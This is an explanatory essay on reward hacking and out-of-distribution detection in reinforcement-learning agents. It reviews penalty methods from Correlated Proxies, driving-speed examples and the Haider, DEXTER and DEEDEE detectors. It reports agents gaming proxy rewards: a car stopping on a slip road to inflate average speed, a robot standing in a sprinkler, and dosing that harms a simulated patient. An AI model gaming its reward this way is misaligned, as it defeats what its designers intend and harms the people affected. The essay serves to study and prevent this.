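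Later work extends the curve to methods that don't train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL, but about the same as that of a quadratic curve in d. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats the 2022 experiments as its closest precedent, and notes that they varied the amount of preference data but did not yield an explicit law for its effect. A developer with a new reward model therefore can't look up how much divergence is safe.

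### Small deviations add up

A chatbot that writes one response has no influence over the prompt, but a car's actions determine where it will be a minute later. If an agent has a 1% chance of taking an unfamiliar action at each step, and the steps are independent, its chance of taking at least one in 500 steps is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 99.3%.

After that, the agent may be in a state that the log doesn't cover. The log then can't show which actions are normal, so π₀(a | s) is itself an extrapolation.

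An agent can also reach unusual states through a series of ordinary actions. Suppose that each minute, drivers on ice close 5% of the gap between their speed and 40 km/h, and their speed also changes randomly with a standard deviation of 2.5 km/h. In the long run, this produces the familiar average of 40 km/h and standard deviation of 8 km/h. If an agent behaves the same way but adds 1.25 km/h every minute, its average speed rises to 65 km/h, where the 5% correction cancels the addition.

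| Quantity | Usual average | Agent's average | Difference in standard deviations | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in speed over one minute, starting from 40 km/h | 0 km/h | 1.25 km/h | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Speed on ice in the long run | 40 km/h | 65 km/h | 3.1 | 4.9 |

A test of each action given the current speed finds almost nothing unusual, although fewer than one in 1,000 icy records shows a speed as high as the agent's average. A stronger penalty on individual actions would reduce the extra 1.25 km/h, but it still wouldn't measure the speed the car reaches, which is what the danger depends on.

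### Penalising occupancy instead

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) compare penalties on actions with penalties on the occupancy measure in *Correlated Proxies*. They assume that the designer has a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and that the designed reward has a positive correlation r with the intended reward over the states and actions this policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the designed reward earns less of the intended reward than the base policy does.

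In their traffic simulation, the designed reward is the average speed of all the cars, and the intended reward is a short commute. Under normal driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But a self-driving car on a motorway slip road can raise the average speed by stopping permanently. The cars behind it never join the motorway, so the traffic already there keeps moving fast. People hardly ever do this, so the correlation under normal driving doesn't reveal the problem.

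Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the improvement in the intended reward:

ΔR / σ ≥ (1 / r) [ΔR̃ / σ̃ − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

Here ΔR and ΔR̃ are the new policy's gains over the base policy in the intended and designed rewards, and σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of those rewards under the base policy. The last term contains the chi-squared divergence between the new occupancy measure μ and the base policy's μ₀:

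χ² = Σ (μ(s, a) − μ₀(s, a))² / μ₀(s, a), summed over all states and actions.

To prove the theorem, Laidlaw and colleagues standardise both rewards and subtract r times the intended one from the designed one. The remainder is the part of the designed reward that is uncorrelated with the intended reward under the base policy, and its variance under that policy is 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from μ₀ to μ can change the average of this remainder by at most √((1 − r²) χ²). If the average designed reward rises by more than this, the average intended reward must rise too.

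Suppose r is 0.8 and the designed reward rises by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the intended reward must rise by at least half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4, the lower limit is −0.25 standard deviations, so the intended reward could fall.

In the driving log, floods make up 0.05% of records. If a new policy spends 0.5% of its time in floods, they add about 0.04 to χ², and if it spends 5%, they add 4.9. A policy that encounters floods no more often than before and drives through them as people do adds nothing. The occupancy penalty therefore responds to changes in how often the agent visits a state, whereas a joint anomaly score responds to the state's rarity and flags every flood. However, if the base policy never encounters a flood, μ₀ is zero there, and the theorem gives no guarantee for a new policy that does.

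A second theorem shows that a penalty on action distributions can't provide a similar guarantee. Its proof uses a state that the agent normally has a small probability of leaving at each step and can never return to. Suppose this probability is 1% and a new policy raises it to 2%. The KL divergence between the two action distributions is only 0.004, but with γ = 0.99 the agent spends a third less time in the original state. If the intended reward is higher there and the designed reward is higher in the state it moves to, the penalised objective can rise while the intended reward falls. The environment in the proof depends on the strength of the penalty, so the theorem doesn't rule out a penalty that works in a particular environment.

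To estimate occupancy, Laidlaw and colleagues train a network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from those of the base policy. As in noise contrastive estimation, the network's odds show how much more common each state-action pair is under the new policy. The agent then loses reward for pairs it visits much more often than the base policy does.

They tested this in the traffic simulation and three other environments. In one, the agent sets lockdown rules in a pandemic, and the designed reward leaves out the rules' political downsides. In another, it gives insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes, and the designed reward gives more weight to the price of insulin than to the patient's health. The last is a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. If the robot stands in a sprinkler, it sees all the tomatoes as watered and earns a high designed reward. The table gives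 the median intended reward over five training runs, with each penalty at its best strength.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Better action penalty | χ² penalty on state and action | Training on the intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
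| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training without a penalty made every result worse than the base policy. The occupancy penalty had its clearest advantage in the insulin simulation. An agent that gives slightly less insulin than usual stays close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose can move far outside the healthy range. In this simulation, the occupancy penalty achieved about 86% of the improvement gained by training on the intended reward, while neither action penalty produced any improvement.

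The other results are less one-sided. In the traffic environment, an action penalty achieved about 73% of the possible improvement, compared with 84% for the occupancy penalty. A χ² occupancy penalty on states alone scored −2.18, much worse than either, so the paper's claim that occupancy penalties consistently do better is too broad. In the pandemic environment, even the best occupancy penalty, a KL penalty on states, achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement.

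These results also use the best strength for each penalty, which Laidlaw and colleagues could identify only because they knew the intended reward. In the traffic simulation, reducing the strength of the χ² penalty to a quarter of its best value lowered the median result from −1.15 to −54.35, almost as bad as with no penalty. The theorem gives a recommended strength, σ̃√(1 − r²), but it depends on r, which the designer can't calculate without knowing the intended reward. She could estimate r by asking people to rate a sample of ordinary behaviour.

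For chatbots that answer a single prompt, the action and occupancy penalties are equivalent because the model doesn't choose its prompts, so the experiment compared only χ² and KL. The χ² penalty rises much faster for responses that have become far more common, and its median score was slightly higher, 16.94 against 16.81. In a separate comparison with the original model's responses, the median win rate was 52.8% for χ² and 51.5% for KL, but one of the five KL runs won only 12% of the time. The experiment used a larger reward model in place of the intended reward, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that enough training could exploit that model too. They expect the choice between action and occupancy to matter more once developers train language models on multi-turn conversations or tool use, where each action changes what the model reads next.

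The guarantee is also relative to the base policy. If the fleet's drivers follow each other too closely, a penalty for leaving their usual states will help preserve that habit. The penalty can also prevent real improvements, since Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in some environments a better policy exists but no policy can raise the lower limit above zero.

### Detecting an unexpected next state

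An agent can also check whether the world responds to its actions as expected. This check uses the distribution p(s′ | s, a), where the state and action are the context and the next state is the behaviour.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) train five neural networks to predict the mean and spread of the next state. The detector draws 200 possible next states from each network and measures their squared distances from the state that actually occurs. It raises an alarm if the combined score exceeds a threshold set on normal data.

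If a network predicts a feature with mean m and standard deviation σ, the average squared distance is

(s′ − m)² + σ².

A detector that averages these distances doesn't divide the error by the spread, so it has the same problem as a Z-score with a single spread. Suppose the model predicts the next speed with a standard deviation of 3 km/h on dry roads and 1 km/h on ice. An error of 3 km/h scores 18 on a dry road, where it is ordinary, but only 10 on ice, where it is three standard deviations. Haider and colleagues note that how the detector combines the distances affects its sensitivity.

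Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, found another weakness. Detectors can fail when errors are correlated over time, as when dust on a camera lens causes similar errors in one reading after another. Earlier tests mostly used independent errors or constant changes such as altered gravity. The new tests kept the amount of noise the same and changed only how strongly each error depended on previous ones. In the simplest test, Haider and colleagues' detector had an area under the ROC curve of about 0.5, no better than guessing. With noisy observations in three control tasks, it averaged 0.59.

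Their own detector, DEXTER, calculates many statistics from the last ten observations and gives them to isolation forests. It scored 0.89 and 0.83 on the two simplest tests and was the best method in 28 of the 30 harder ones. However, the next-state detector usually did much better when the disturbance was severe, such as a strong force on the robot. In CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the next-state detector scored 0.90 to 1.00 on severe disturbances, and DEXTER scored 0.55 to 0.71. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest using both detectors.

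The dusty lens resembles the agent that adds 1.25 km/h every minute, since each step looks ordinary and only the sequence is unusual. An extended version of DEXTER accumulates evidence across steps by keeping a running total of how far the anomaly scores exceed their normal average, and resets it to zero whenever it would become negative. This doesn't help if the scores don't rise when the change occurs. With the same running total, the next-state detector raised no alarm before the end of the simplest tests.

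Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) tried simpler statistics in *DEEDEE*, using only the average over an episode and a measure of similarity to the training data. They report about 5 percentage points more accuracy than strong rivals, with about 600 times less computation. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that prediction errors tend to grow late in a sequence even when nothing is wrong, so a detector may respond to the passage of time and produce false detections. One remedy would be to add the time step to the context, so that late errors are compared with other late errors.

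### Predictable events with an untested reward

Even a perfect next-state detector would miss many reward errors. When a car stops on the slip road in the traffic simulation, it stays there and the cars behind it queue. A good model of traffic would predict this, yet the designed reward is badly wrong. In the driving example, the designed reward can be right or wrong whether or not the next state is predictable.

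| Event | Is the next state as predicted? | Has the designer tested the reward here? |
|---|---|---|
| A car holds 40 km/h on ice | Yes | Yes |
| A gust pushes a car sideways on a dry road | No | Yes |
| A car with studded tyres holds 85 km/h on ice | Yes | No |
| A car loses its grip in a flood | No | No |

An alarm about the gust is useful because the agent plans with a model that has just been wrong. But the alarm doesn't mean that the designer would now want something different. The car with studded tyres has the opposite problem, and the agent needs a record of the designer's tests to recognise it.

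Haider et al. and Nasvytis et al. tested their detectors on disturbances to the environment or the sensors, so their results can't show how well such detectors find reward errors. Haider et al. expect an alarm only when a disturbance is severe enough to affect the agent's performance. A designer who measures performance with a faulty reward may consider a harmful change unimportant.

The simulations in *Correlated Proxies* could provide a direct test, because they include both the designed and the intended reward. A researcher could fit a context score and a conditional score to the base policy's behaviour, then measure how well each predicts the difference between the two rewards in new states. The slip road would be a hard case, because stopping is normal in a queue and becomes unusual only after the car has had several chances to move.

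### Responding to an alarm

Nasvytis and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that parks at the side of the road after an alarm. *Uncertainty-based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* instead suggests handing control to a human supervisor. As before, the better response depends on whether the speed or the road is unusual.

At 85 km/h on ice, the agent can slow down towards 40 without help. But if it closes only 5% of the gap each minute, as the drivers in the earlier example do, it will need about 29 minutes to reach 50 km/h. To slow down sooner, it has to brake more firmly than usual without skidding, and a penalty on unfamiliar actions would discourage this. The training penalty can therefore conflict with the response to an alarm. An occupancy penalty conflicts less, because the agent loses less reward once it is back at a common speed.

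The agent should also check that the feature responds to its actions. If the speedometer is stuck at 85 while the car is doing 40, an agent that keeps braking until the reading returns to normal will stop in the middle of the road. A next-state detector helps because a reading that doesn't change during braking is very improbable given the action.

In a new context such as a flood, the agent should ask a person, but it also needs a fallback action while it waits. Parking isn't safe everywhere, so the designer needs some idea of where the agent will use the fallback before choosing it. The person's answer should also go into the record of tested rewards. If they approve 25 km/h in one flood, the agent has learned something about that speed in that depth of water, but little about driving at 50 km/h.

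Frequent requests would make this system impractical. If each normal step had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 99.3% of 500-step journeys would include at least one. To limit false alarms to 1% of journeys, the rate per step would have to be about 0.002%, and a conformal test would need roughly 50,000 calibration records to raise any alarm at that level. The extended version of DEXTER instead sets its threshold using the highest running total in each normal episode. This directly controls the share of journeys with a false alarm, even when neighbouring steps are related, but the designer still needs enough normal journeys in each context to estimate how high the total usually gets.
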